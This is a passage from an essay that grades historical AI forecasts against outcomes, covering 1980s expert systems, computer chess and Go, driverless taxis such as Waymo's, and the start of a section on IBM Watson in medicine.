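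Ohlander correctly predicted what would happen to the companies, but he was wrong about funding. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office severely cut spending on AI. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed the same year. Complaints in the New York Times about slow progress in AI peaked in 1988.

Schank's chain of events explains only part of this. Senator attributes the fall of the Lisp machines to general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers and could sell at much lower prices. The makers of Lisp machines would have been in trouble even if every expert system had worked. Software companies had a different problem, because many sold *shells*, which were inference engines without any rules, and left customers to write the rules, the most expensive part of the work.

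Drew McDermott's worst case was too bleak about both Japan and the startups. The Fifth Generation project ran its full ten years. Senator reports that, of the four best-known expert-system companies, Carnegie Group lasted until a British firm bought it in 1998 and Inference until a takeover in 1999. Teknowledge stayed in business until at least 2007, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

Expert systems also remained in use after the slump began. Senator counted titles at an annual conference, founded in 1989, that at first accepted only applications already in use. "Expert" appeared in 6 of 30 titles in 1989, 8 of 21 in 1991 and 1 of 17 in 1995. Some of the later decline may reflect a change of vocabulary. At the 1984 panel, an employee of a large corporation said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". Database companies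 such as Oracle later built rule processing into their ordinary products, where few customers would have thought of it as AI.

### Narrow tools or human-level AI?

Muehlhauser concludes, while calling the evidence mixed, that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs and not about human-level AI. The companies' own statements support him, since DuPont and IBM predicted how many systems they would have and Digital reported savings. He also notes that the few dated forecasts of human-level AI he had from those years were based on trends in computing power, not on expert systems. These forecasts are weaker support because they come from the collection he considers unrepresentative.

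The Fifth Generation fits his conclusion badly. The government-backed plan described computers with nearly human intelligence, in wide use within two decades, and so promised much more than a better way to check orders. Some customers also expected more than the sellers of expert systems could deliver. McDermott and colleagues record Schank's story of a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert-system companies. The developer believed that such a program held everything a specialist knew and was "just like a person". When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

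Muehlhauser's judgment therefore holds for what American companies said they would do with expert systems, but not for the Japanese plan or for everything the public believed. R1 met a narrow promise, so its success doesn't count as a correct forecast for people who expected a machine that thought like a person.

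## Chess and Go

Forecasts about board games are easier to judge than forecasts about expert systems, because a match has a winner and a date. They were wrong in both directions. One forecaster expected a computer to become chess champion 30 years before one did, and another expected computers to take at least 80 years longer to win at Go than they did.

### Simon's forecast and Levy's bet

In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*). The first complete chess program appeared at about that time, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts its strength at about 800 rating points, the level of a beginner. By Simon's deadline in 1967, the best program played like an average tournament player. A computer first beat a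 reigning world champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after the deadline, and the title was not at stake.

In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it wouldn't. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the stake more than doubled when other researchers, including Seymour Papert, joined in. Levy won the bet in Toronto in August 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. He finally lost a match to a computer in December 1989, by four games to none, although bookmakers had strongly favored him. McCarthy's forecast was therefore about eleven years too early.

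The 1978 match was harder than Levy had expected, and it changed his mind about computers' long-term prospects. That November, he wrote in The Spectator (1978) that the world champion might well be a computer program "within a decade or two". In an interview with Omni magazine the next year, reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said that ten years earlier he would have called the idea nonsense. Deep Blue's win in 1997, 19 years after the Spectator article, fell within Levy's forecast range.

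### How a chess program searches

A chess program builds a tree of possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Each move by one player is a *ply*. At the end of each sequence of moves, an *evaluation function* scores the position, mostly by counting the pieces and adjusting for things like king safety. The program then works backward, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

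A typical position offers about 38 moves, so looking ten plies ahead would mean examining about 6 quadrillion positions. *Alpha-beta pruning* lets a program skip most of them. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level, and then finds that one reply to move B loses it a knight. It can drop B without looking at the other replies, because B is already worse than A. In a 1990 Scientific American article, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues wrote that with pruning, each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by about six instead of 38. Their machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second, so it could search ten plies, or about 60 million positions, in 80 seconds.

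Searching one ply deeper required a computer six times as fast and reportedly added about 200 points to a program's rating. Computers were getting faster by a roughly constant factor every year, so their ratings rose in a nearly straight line.

### Ratings and a straight line

The Elo system predicts a player's score from the difference in ratings, then adjusts the rating after a set of games according to the results:

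new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

A program rated 2400 that plays ten games against opponents rated 2600 should score about 2.4 points. If it scores 4, its rating rises by 16 when *K*, the constant that controls how quickly ratings change, is 10. The World Chess Federation uses a larger *K* for beginners. Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that players usually call someone rated 2200 a master and that the grandmaster title requires 2500. Bobby Fischer's peak rating was 2785 and Garry Kasparov's was 2851.

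| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | 800 |
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | 1500 |
| 1974 | Chess 4.0 and Kaissa | 1600 |
| 1979 | A later version of Chess 4.0 | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2700–2850 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3558 |

The 1974 figure comes from Levy's 1984 article in Creative Computing, and most of the others up to 1990 come from Hsu and colleagues. Deep Blue played too few games for a reliable rating, so its range combines a contemporary estimate with one that Regan based on the quality of its moves. The last two figures come from a Swedish association that plays programs against each other, so they aren't strictly comparable with ratings earned against people.

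A forecaster in 1980 who fitted a line to the first four ratings would have found that it rose by 50 points a year and reached Fischer's 2785, the highest rating anyone had then achieved, in about 1995. Adding Belle's rating in 1985 hardly changes the forecast. Both forecasts would have been only two years too early.

With so few ratings, the predicted date depends heavily on the starting year. A forecaster who used only the 1974 and 1979 ratings would have found a rise of 80 points a year and predicted a computer champion in 1989. Starting from 1966 would have given 1999. The 1957 rating is also doubtful, because AI Impacts took it from a chart that cites no source.

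Levy drew such a line at the time. According to Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion among chess enthusiasts, he extrapolated from the 1967 to 1985 ratings and arrived at 1994. That was three years too early, but his line held up better than the trend in factory robots because chess ratings depended on computing power, which kept growing. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the Swedish ratings rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and that the largest jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of ordinary progress.

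Extrapolating from computer speed worked less well. Hsu and colleagues planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, about 1,300 times as many as Deep Thought. At 200 rating points for every sixfold increase in speed, that would add 800 points, and they projected a rating of 3400. But Regan cites an experiment from the early 1980s in which the gain from each extra ply of search began to shrink beyond a depth of seven. Deep Blue, the resulting machine, was several hundred points weaker than projected.

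### Press forecasts before Deep Blue

Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reported that the chess establishment had held computers in contempt until the year before, when a Northwestern program won two tournaments against people. The article quoted former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, who was writing his own program, on the advantages of a machine that never tired. He gave no date in the passage, so his remarks can't be scored for accuracy. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

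In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied. Ten months later Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, so Kasparov's forecast was off by at least eleven years.

Larsen's defeat prompted a burst of forecasts that were too early. In February 1989 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, reported a prediction by Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. The columnist, Rocks, was more careful than Berliner. His column, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, called programmers' past predictions "wildly optimistic" but added that chess writers who said "never" had always been wrong too. Rocks mistakenly named Berliner as head of the Deep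 Thought project, which gave the forecast extra authority. Hsu and colleagues wrote that the university's chess faculty had no connection with their team.

Berliner was also more cautious in a scientific journal than in the newspaper. In a 1990 paper that Regan quotes, he and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". The two statements are compatible if he expected programmers to add the knowledge quickly, but the newspaper reported only the three-year forecast.

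Kasparov beat Deep Thought twice in October 1989. The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) reported that he then predicted machines would beat strong grandmasters in two or three years. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported a forecast by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be world champion within four years. Hsu and colleagues wrote in Scientific American that their next machine might win "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov conceded to them that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, but said it would not beat Karpov or him.

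Other specialists expected a much longer wait. At the 1989 computer championship, Levy and a co-author asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would beat the world champion. Phelps and Whitley report a median answer of about 2000 and a mean of 2005, excluding those who said never. Levy himself answered 2014, although the line he drew in 1986 was 14 years closer to the actual date. Robert Hyatt, who had written a champion program, answered 2000, but in 1993 he changed his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years on a type of pawn that his program couldn't judge properly, and he thought the best players would exploit such weaknesses. In Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991, *IJCAI 1991 Panel*), the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer similarly expected existing methods to fall short "for a long time to come", even on a machine 1,000 times as fast. Hyatt and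 Schaeffer were right that programs misjudged many positions, but they underestimated how often a deep search would win anyway.

Even short-range forecasts of the final match were wrong. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six again in the 1997 rematch. He lost that match with two and a half points.

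One match didn't settle which player was stronger. Levy (1997) judged only that Deep Blue was among the world's top four. On the Swedish rating list, a program's rating first passed the highest human rating in 2006, the year the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. By that stricter test, forecasts that named 1994 were twelve years too early, and Levy's forecast of 2014 was eight years too late.

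### Why chess methods failed at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 moves. With perfect pruning, the number of positions to search grows about 16-fold, roughly the square root of 250, with each further move by either player. Searching ten moves ahead, five by each player, therefore requires about a trillion positions, which would have taken Deep Thought 15 days per move. Even then, the program would have estimated poorly who was ahead. Counting pieces gives a rough score in chess, but all Go stones are alike, and whether a group of them survives may depend on moves far in the future.

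In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study, suggesting that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. The programs of the time made this sound reasonable. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a 1998 game in which The Many Faces of Go, a leading program, lost to a strong amateur despite starting with 29 extra stones on the board.

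The first big improvement was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which programmers began using in 2006. The program plays many partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each move leads to a win. This gives it an estimate of a position's value without an evaluation function. To decide which move to try next, many versions choose the one with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*)

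where *w* is the move's wins, *n* its trials, *N* the trials of all moves together, and *c* a constant. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 games and move B has won 5 of 10. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.82 and B scores 1.19, so the program tries B, which it has hardly tested. As the trials add up, it spends more and more of its time on the moves that win.

The method brought programs up to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In May 2014 Wired published an article by Alan Levinovitz on computer Go. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs, told him that a machine might win without a handicap in maybe ten years, but said he didn't like making predictions. A summary on the website Big Think turned this into "Experts predict" and "at least 10 years", which left out Coulom's doubt and made one programmer's guess sound like a consensus.

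AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One had learned from human games which moves were likely to be good, so the program could ignore most of the 250 possible moves. The other estimated who would win from a given position, which it had learned from games the program played against itself. Programmers had failed to write an evaluation function for this by hand. AlphaGo also used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022).

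AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Extrapolating from several years of almost no progress would have predicted a much later win over Lee, because the earlier results did not reflect what neural networks would add.

| Forecast | Voice | Date implied | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (1957 talk) | Researcher (Simon) | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
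| Chess champion (The Spectator, 1978) | Chess master writing himself (Levy) | 1988–1998 | 1997 | None |
| Chess champion (trend line, 1986) | Chess master (Levy) | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Win over a grandmaster (press conference, 1988) | World champion (Kasparov) | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
| Stronger than Kasparov (The Press, 1989) | Researcher (Berliner) | 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
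| Chess champion (survey, 1989) | 43 specialists, median | 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Chess champion (Compute!, 1990) | Official of a computing society (Adams) | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Chess champion (Scientific American, 1990) | The machine's builders (Hsu and colleagues) | 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Win at Go (New York Times, 1997) | Scientist outside the field (Hut) | 2097 or later | 2016 | At least 81 years too late |
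| Win at Go (Wired, 2014) | Researcher (Coulom) | 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |

Journalists did not predict any of these dates themselves, but they chose whom to quote. In 1989 and 1990, these publications reported the hopes of people close to the machines, while most of the surveyed specialists expected a longer wait.

### What the wins meant for general intelligence

When the 1997 Deep Blue match began, the New York Times reported that pundits were calling it "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Fast and Horvitz). Robert Levinson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, disagreed that month in the campus newspaper, UC Santa Cruz Currents. He said IBM had written "a terrific program to play chess, that's all," and that the program could not even explain its own wins. Levinson's view held up better, because the machine's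 chips generated and scored chess moves and were useless for most other tasks. Deep Blue's victory refuted the early researchers' belief that whoever mastered chess would have found the principles of all intelligence.

Some programmers then placed that hope in Go. The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), a summary of a New York Times article, quotes David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, as saying that a strong Go program would "teach us more about making computers think like people" than a chess program had. ChessBase's *Forget chess* replied that a "number-crunching brute force solution" would probably come first, as it had in chess. Both were partly right, since AlphaGo needed enormous computing power but also recognized promising patterns in a way that Deep Blue could not.

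Its methods also proved more general than Deep Blue's. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess with a similar combination of search and neural networks, and AI Impacts puts its rating just below 3500. But chess and Go have fixed rules, a clear winner and a fully visible board. AlphaZero could practice against itself millions of times without risk, which is impossible for most human work.

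Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, published before the match with Lee, called ten-player no-limit poker the "final vestige of our recreational supremacy". Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a program can't simply search from a known position. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at the six-player version.

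## Self-driving cars

Unlike a chess program, a self-driving car has to work out from its sensors what is on the road and handle other drivers who break the rules. Many forecasters of the mid-2010s expected cars to manage this by about 2020, and many of the forecasts described a private car that would drive itself anywhere. Driverless taxis did open to the public in 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. By late 2026 they were running in about 15 American cities, within mapped areas and with remote staff who could help a car that got stuck.

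### From desert races to taxis

DARPA held the first of three contests for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. None of the 15 starters finished the roughly 140-mile course, and the best covered less than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's came first. The 2007 contest took place on mock city streets at a disused air force base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and avoid one another. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and the winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged about 14 miles an hour. All three courses were closed to the public and had no pedestrians, so the results were weak evidence of how the vehicles would cope with a real city.

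Google then hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. According to Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, Google relied mainly on its experience in mapping. People first drove sensor-equipped cars along the roads, and Google's computers turned the recordings into detailed maps. Pickens's *Google Secretly Tests Autonomous Cars In Traffic* summarized the New York Times's report that, by October 2010, seven test cars had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention and more than 140,000 with occasional human control. Each car carried a person at the wheel and a technician beside them.

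In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype without a steering wheel. Google's self-driving project became a company, Waymo, the following year. Waymo began running some test cars near Phoenix with no one in the driver's seat in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. Its cars reached one million miles without a driver in early 2023, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in those miles that a human driver would normally have reported to the police.

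The service then grew quickly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that at this rate Waymo could reach a million by early 2026. Waymo instead reached 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and still described its total as more than half a million in November. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September. FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure* gives 15 cities by late October and 6 million driverless miles a week by late November.

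Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the center of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and General Motors suspended the service and later closed it. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. A month later he said it would double, which would make about 60. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis all still had a driver on board or a chase car behind them. The Chinese company Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless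 rides a week in late 2025.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a driver in five cities, up to June 2026. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports required by the federal road safety agency and publishes enough data for outsiders to repeat the calculation. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer, but that figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average drivers.

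It is hard to choose a human crash rate for comparison because people often don't report their crashes. The federal agency estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, which is still large. The comparison is also with an average that includes drunk drivers and people in old cars.

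An earlier peer-reviewed study, described by eWeek, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over 56 million miles, so the advantage held up as the distance grew almost fivefold, to 271 million miles. That distance is still too short for a useful comparison of deaths. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, a rate that would produce only three or four deaths over 271 million miles. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal", but it states in the notes on its safety page that no perfect comparison between human and automated drivers exists.

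Analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where California's regulators found trouble. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that on November 5 three Waymos drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and that a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on November 11, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the Burlingame incident had caused no injuries or collisions. A regulator concerned about road workers still has good reason to act before any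 occur, and crash rates from city streets do not show how safely the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

### What the press forecast

The New York Times announced Google's project in October 2010 in John Markoff's *Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic*. The article reported that even the most optimistic predictions put deployment more than eight years away, or late 2018 at the earliest. Waymo began selling rides with safety drivers to a limited group of customers around Phoenix in December 2018, and opened rides without them in October 2020. The forecast was correct on either date, and a reader who planned for about 2019 would have been close.

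Two days later, a blog summarized the news under the headline *Google Could Own the Road in Eight Years* (2010), which presented the earliest possible date for deployment as the expected date for dominance. Others who followed the work were cautious. Templeton (2010), in *Google robocar breakthrough*, thought commercial opportunities were "still years away", and John Leonard, a professor at MIT, later told the Times that he worried about "public misunderstanding of what has been accomplished", according to MIT News.

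By 2015 the headlines were bolder. The *Guardian* told readers that they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think* (Levin, 2015), a headline in *Fortune*, cannot be scored because it depends on how soon each reader thought the cars were coming. In 2016 *Business Insider* announced that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. The headline did not mention that this number, from the publisher's own research service, included any car that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited or no help from the driver. A car that keeps its lane while the driver watches the road meets that definition, and 10 million such cars by 2020 may have been about right.

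Most of the other well-known dates came from companies. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Nissan promised in 2013 to sell several affordable self-driving models by 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would build large numbers of taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021. The same year, John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

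| Forecast | Voice | Horizon | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2010 | Reporter, summarizing others | More than 8 years | No deployment before late 2018 | True |
| Brin, 2012 | Company | 5 years | Ordinary people can experience the technology by 2017 | Partly true: selected Phoenix residents rode from 2017, with safety drivers |
| Nissan, 2013 | Company | 7 years | Several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020 | False |
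| Guardian, 2015 | Headline | 5 years | Readers become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020 | False |
| Business Insider, 2016 | Headline, from the publisher's research service | 4 years | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | False as worded, perhaps true of driver assistance |
| Ford, 2016 | Company | 5 years | Taxis without steering wheels in large numbers by 2021 | False |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Company | 5 years | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | False |
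| Musk, 2019 | Company | 1 year | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | False |

The only forecast in a reporter's own words, Markoff's, was also the only one that held up, though he was passing on the predictions of people he didn't name. When newspapers reported company promises, readers could at least see who was making them and discount them accordingly, but the Guardian and Business Insider headlines stated a date as fact.

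These eight forecasts are among the best remembered of the decade, so they aren't a fair sample for estimating the press's error rate. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions, mostly by executives and mostly from around 2017. Eighteen had target dates by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. He chose the predictions to show how strong the hype was, and he judges them by a strict definition of self-driving. But the two largest promises in the table above fail by any definition, because Tesla had a few dozen taxis in 2025, not a million, and Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

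### Brooks's dates

Brooks published his own forecasts in January 2018, when many readers thought them very pessimistic. Most of his forecasts about taxis gave a "no earlier than" date.

| Brooks's forecast | No earlier than | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
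| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

The first forecast depends on whether a suburb counts as a major city. If it does, Brooks was wrong by less than three months.

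The fifty-city forecast will very likely hold, but by a smaller margin than Brooks supposed. In mid-2026 he expected Waymo to finish the year with ten cities and pointed out that it would then have to quintuple that number in 2027 to reach fifty. Waymo already had 14 by September. It grew from five cities to 15 in ten months, and tripling again by the end of 2027 would still leave it short, at 45. The freeway ban and two recalls in 2026 make growth at that rate less likely.

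Brooks himself wrote that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like" the one in the last forecast, eight years ahead of his date. He declines to mark the forecast as wrong because remote staff can intervene, and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. In two dozen rides during 2025, a Waymo rarely dropped him right at his house. His complaint about stops has some merit, since the forecast specified arbitrary stops. The objection about remote staff is harder to accept because he waived it for the fifty-city forecast, where waiving it didn't change the result. Brooks's date was much too late for a reader in 2018 who wanted to know when a person in San Francisco could summon a car with nobody in it.

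### What "self-driving" used to mean

Brooks defends his forecasts by pointing out that the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed. When he made them, he writes, people understood the term to mean a car that went where its passengers told it to, with no further human control, and they mostly pictured a family car. By 2026 the term usually meant a taxi service.

Engineers describe the difference with a scale of levels from SAE International, a professional association. A level 4 car can drive without needing a person to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions. A level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. Brooks noted that, as of January 2026, nobody was claiming to have reached level 5.

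A level 4 taxi is much easier to build than a level 5 family car. The taxi company chooses and maps the streets, and keeps the cars near a depot where people clean and charge them. It can also spend more on sensors, because a taxi earns money all day, and it can suspend service when snow is forecast. A level 5 family car would have to go wherever its owner wanted, including down an unmapped track in snow.

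The Guardian's readers could reasonably have expected a self-driving family car, and so could Tesla's customers. According to Brooks, many of them paid for self-driving software because Tesla had said their own cars could work as taxis when they weren't using them. But the change in meaning doesn't excuse Ford or Lyft, which had forecast taxis from the start and were still wrong about when they would arrive and how many there would be.

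### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives a self-driving car when its software can't determine how to proceed. Brooks saw what was probably a routine case outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading on a steep, narrow street with a long pallet sticking out from the back, and an empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze past. Brooks stood in its way three times. After a pause, the car turned partway around, stopped for a few seconds and drove off uphill. He inferred that someone had looked through its cameras and marked a spot for it to move to, and that the software had then planned the rest of the trip.

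On December 20, 2025, a power cut spread across San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same. In a statement Brooks quotes, Waymo explained that its cars sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and more cars got stuck behind them.

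A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day, ten requests arrive every minute and no car waits. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait in the intersection for five minutes before it gets an answer.

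Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. It also said it would send the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed through dark signals with less hesitation. Brooks reads this as removing a safety check because there weren't enough people to carry it out. It could also be a sensible correction if the staff had nearly always answered yes. Waymo hasn't said how often they did.

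### Whether remote help counts

Defenders of the word "autonomous" can reply that a car that occasionally asks for advice is still driving itself. The software does all the steering and braking and has to keep the car safe while it waits for an answer. Brooks accepts that this is different from a person taking the wheel in real time, but argues that level 4 promised cars that didn't need such help. SAE's definitions, as revised in 2021, contradict this. They treat advice to a driverless car as remote assistance, separate from remote driving, and allow it at level 4.

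The reply is stronger if help is rare. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that companies didn't publish the rate but that people believed it was once "every few miles". Help seems to be rarer than that in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the state from July to September, during 33.3 million miles of driving. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. The two rates may not measure the same thing, since a car can request help without stopping.

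The state's total comes to about 73 stops an hour. If each took two minutes, two or three people could handle the average load for all of California. They would cost far less than a driver in every car, so the need for remote staff hardly weakens the economic case for driverless taxis. Other workers add to the cost, including gig workers whom Waymo pays around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. The power cut also showed that staffing for the average load is not enough, because hundreds of cars need help at once in a blackout or an earthquake.

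The remote staff shouldn't change the verdict on a forecast that passengers would ride with nobody at the wheel, but they should change it for a forecast that taxis would run without human help, which is closer to what some of the companies implied.

For years journalists compared companies using California's count of disengagements, which depended partly on where each company tested. Suppose company A has one disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet roads and one every 1,000 downtown, while company B has them twice as often in both places, one every 5,000 miles and one every 500. Each company drives 100,000 miles, but A does 90% of its testing downtown and B does 90% on quiet roads. A reports 91 disengagements and B reports 38, so a newspaper that ranked them by this count would put the worse company first.

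The number of disengagements also depended on what companies told their test drivers. A company that told drivers to take over at the first doubt tested more safely but would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait. In 2010 a reader of Templeton's blog asked how many times Google's cars would have crashed in their 140,000 miles if the people in them had trusted the computer. Once a driver takes over, no one can observe whether the car would have crashed, so engineers have to estimate this by simulating what the car would have done.

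## AI in medicine: IBM Watson and radiology

Two forecasts of the 2010s led newspaper readers to expect rapid progress in medical AI. After IBM's Watson computer won a television quiz in 2011, journalists, executives and some doctors expected it to become an expert medical adviser within a few years. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, within five years or possibly ten. He was partly right about images, but the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016 and still has a shortage.

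### How Watson won the quiz

The clues on *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show, cover almost any subject and often contain puns. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM's system found an answer in about three seconds. It first looked in the clue for a word that gave the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. Watson could answer correctly only if the right answer was among these candidates. For about 85% of clues, it was in the top 250.

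A quick filter reduced the candidate answers to about 100, and more than 50 scoring programs then checked them against further passages of text. For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, the search found a sentence about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. A program that counts shared words would score Ford and Nixon almost equally, but one that analyzes grammar would favor Nixon because he was the one pardoned. Watson then combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence score, using a model that IBM had trained on earlier questions.

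Watson pressed the buzzer only when its confidence was high enough. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical system that knows the answer to 40% of all clues. If its confidence scores were perfect and it attempted only the half of the clues it was surest of, 80% of its answers would be right. A quiz contestant can stay silent when unsure, but doctors most want advice on the hard cases.

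### From clues to patients

Some medical questions look like quiz clues. A presentation published by NIST, the U.S. standards agency, mentions 5,000 questions from a doctors' quiz competition. In one, contestants must name the syndrome that combines joint pain, abdominal pain, a particular rash and a kidney problem. The question has one right answer, and its writer had already picked out the four facts that matter.

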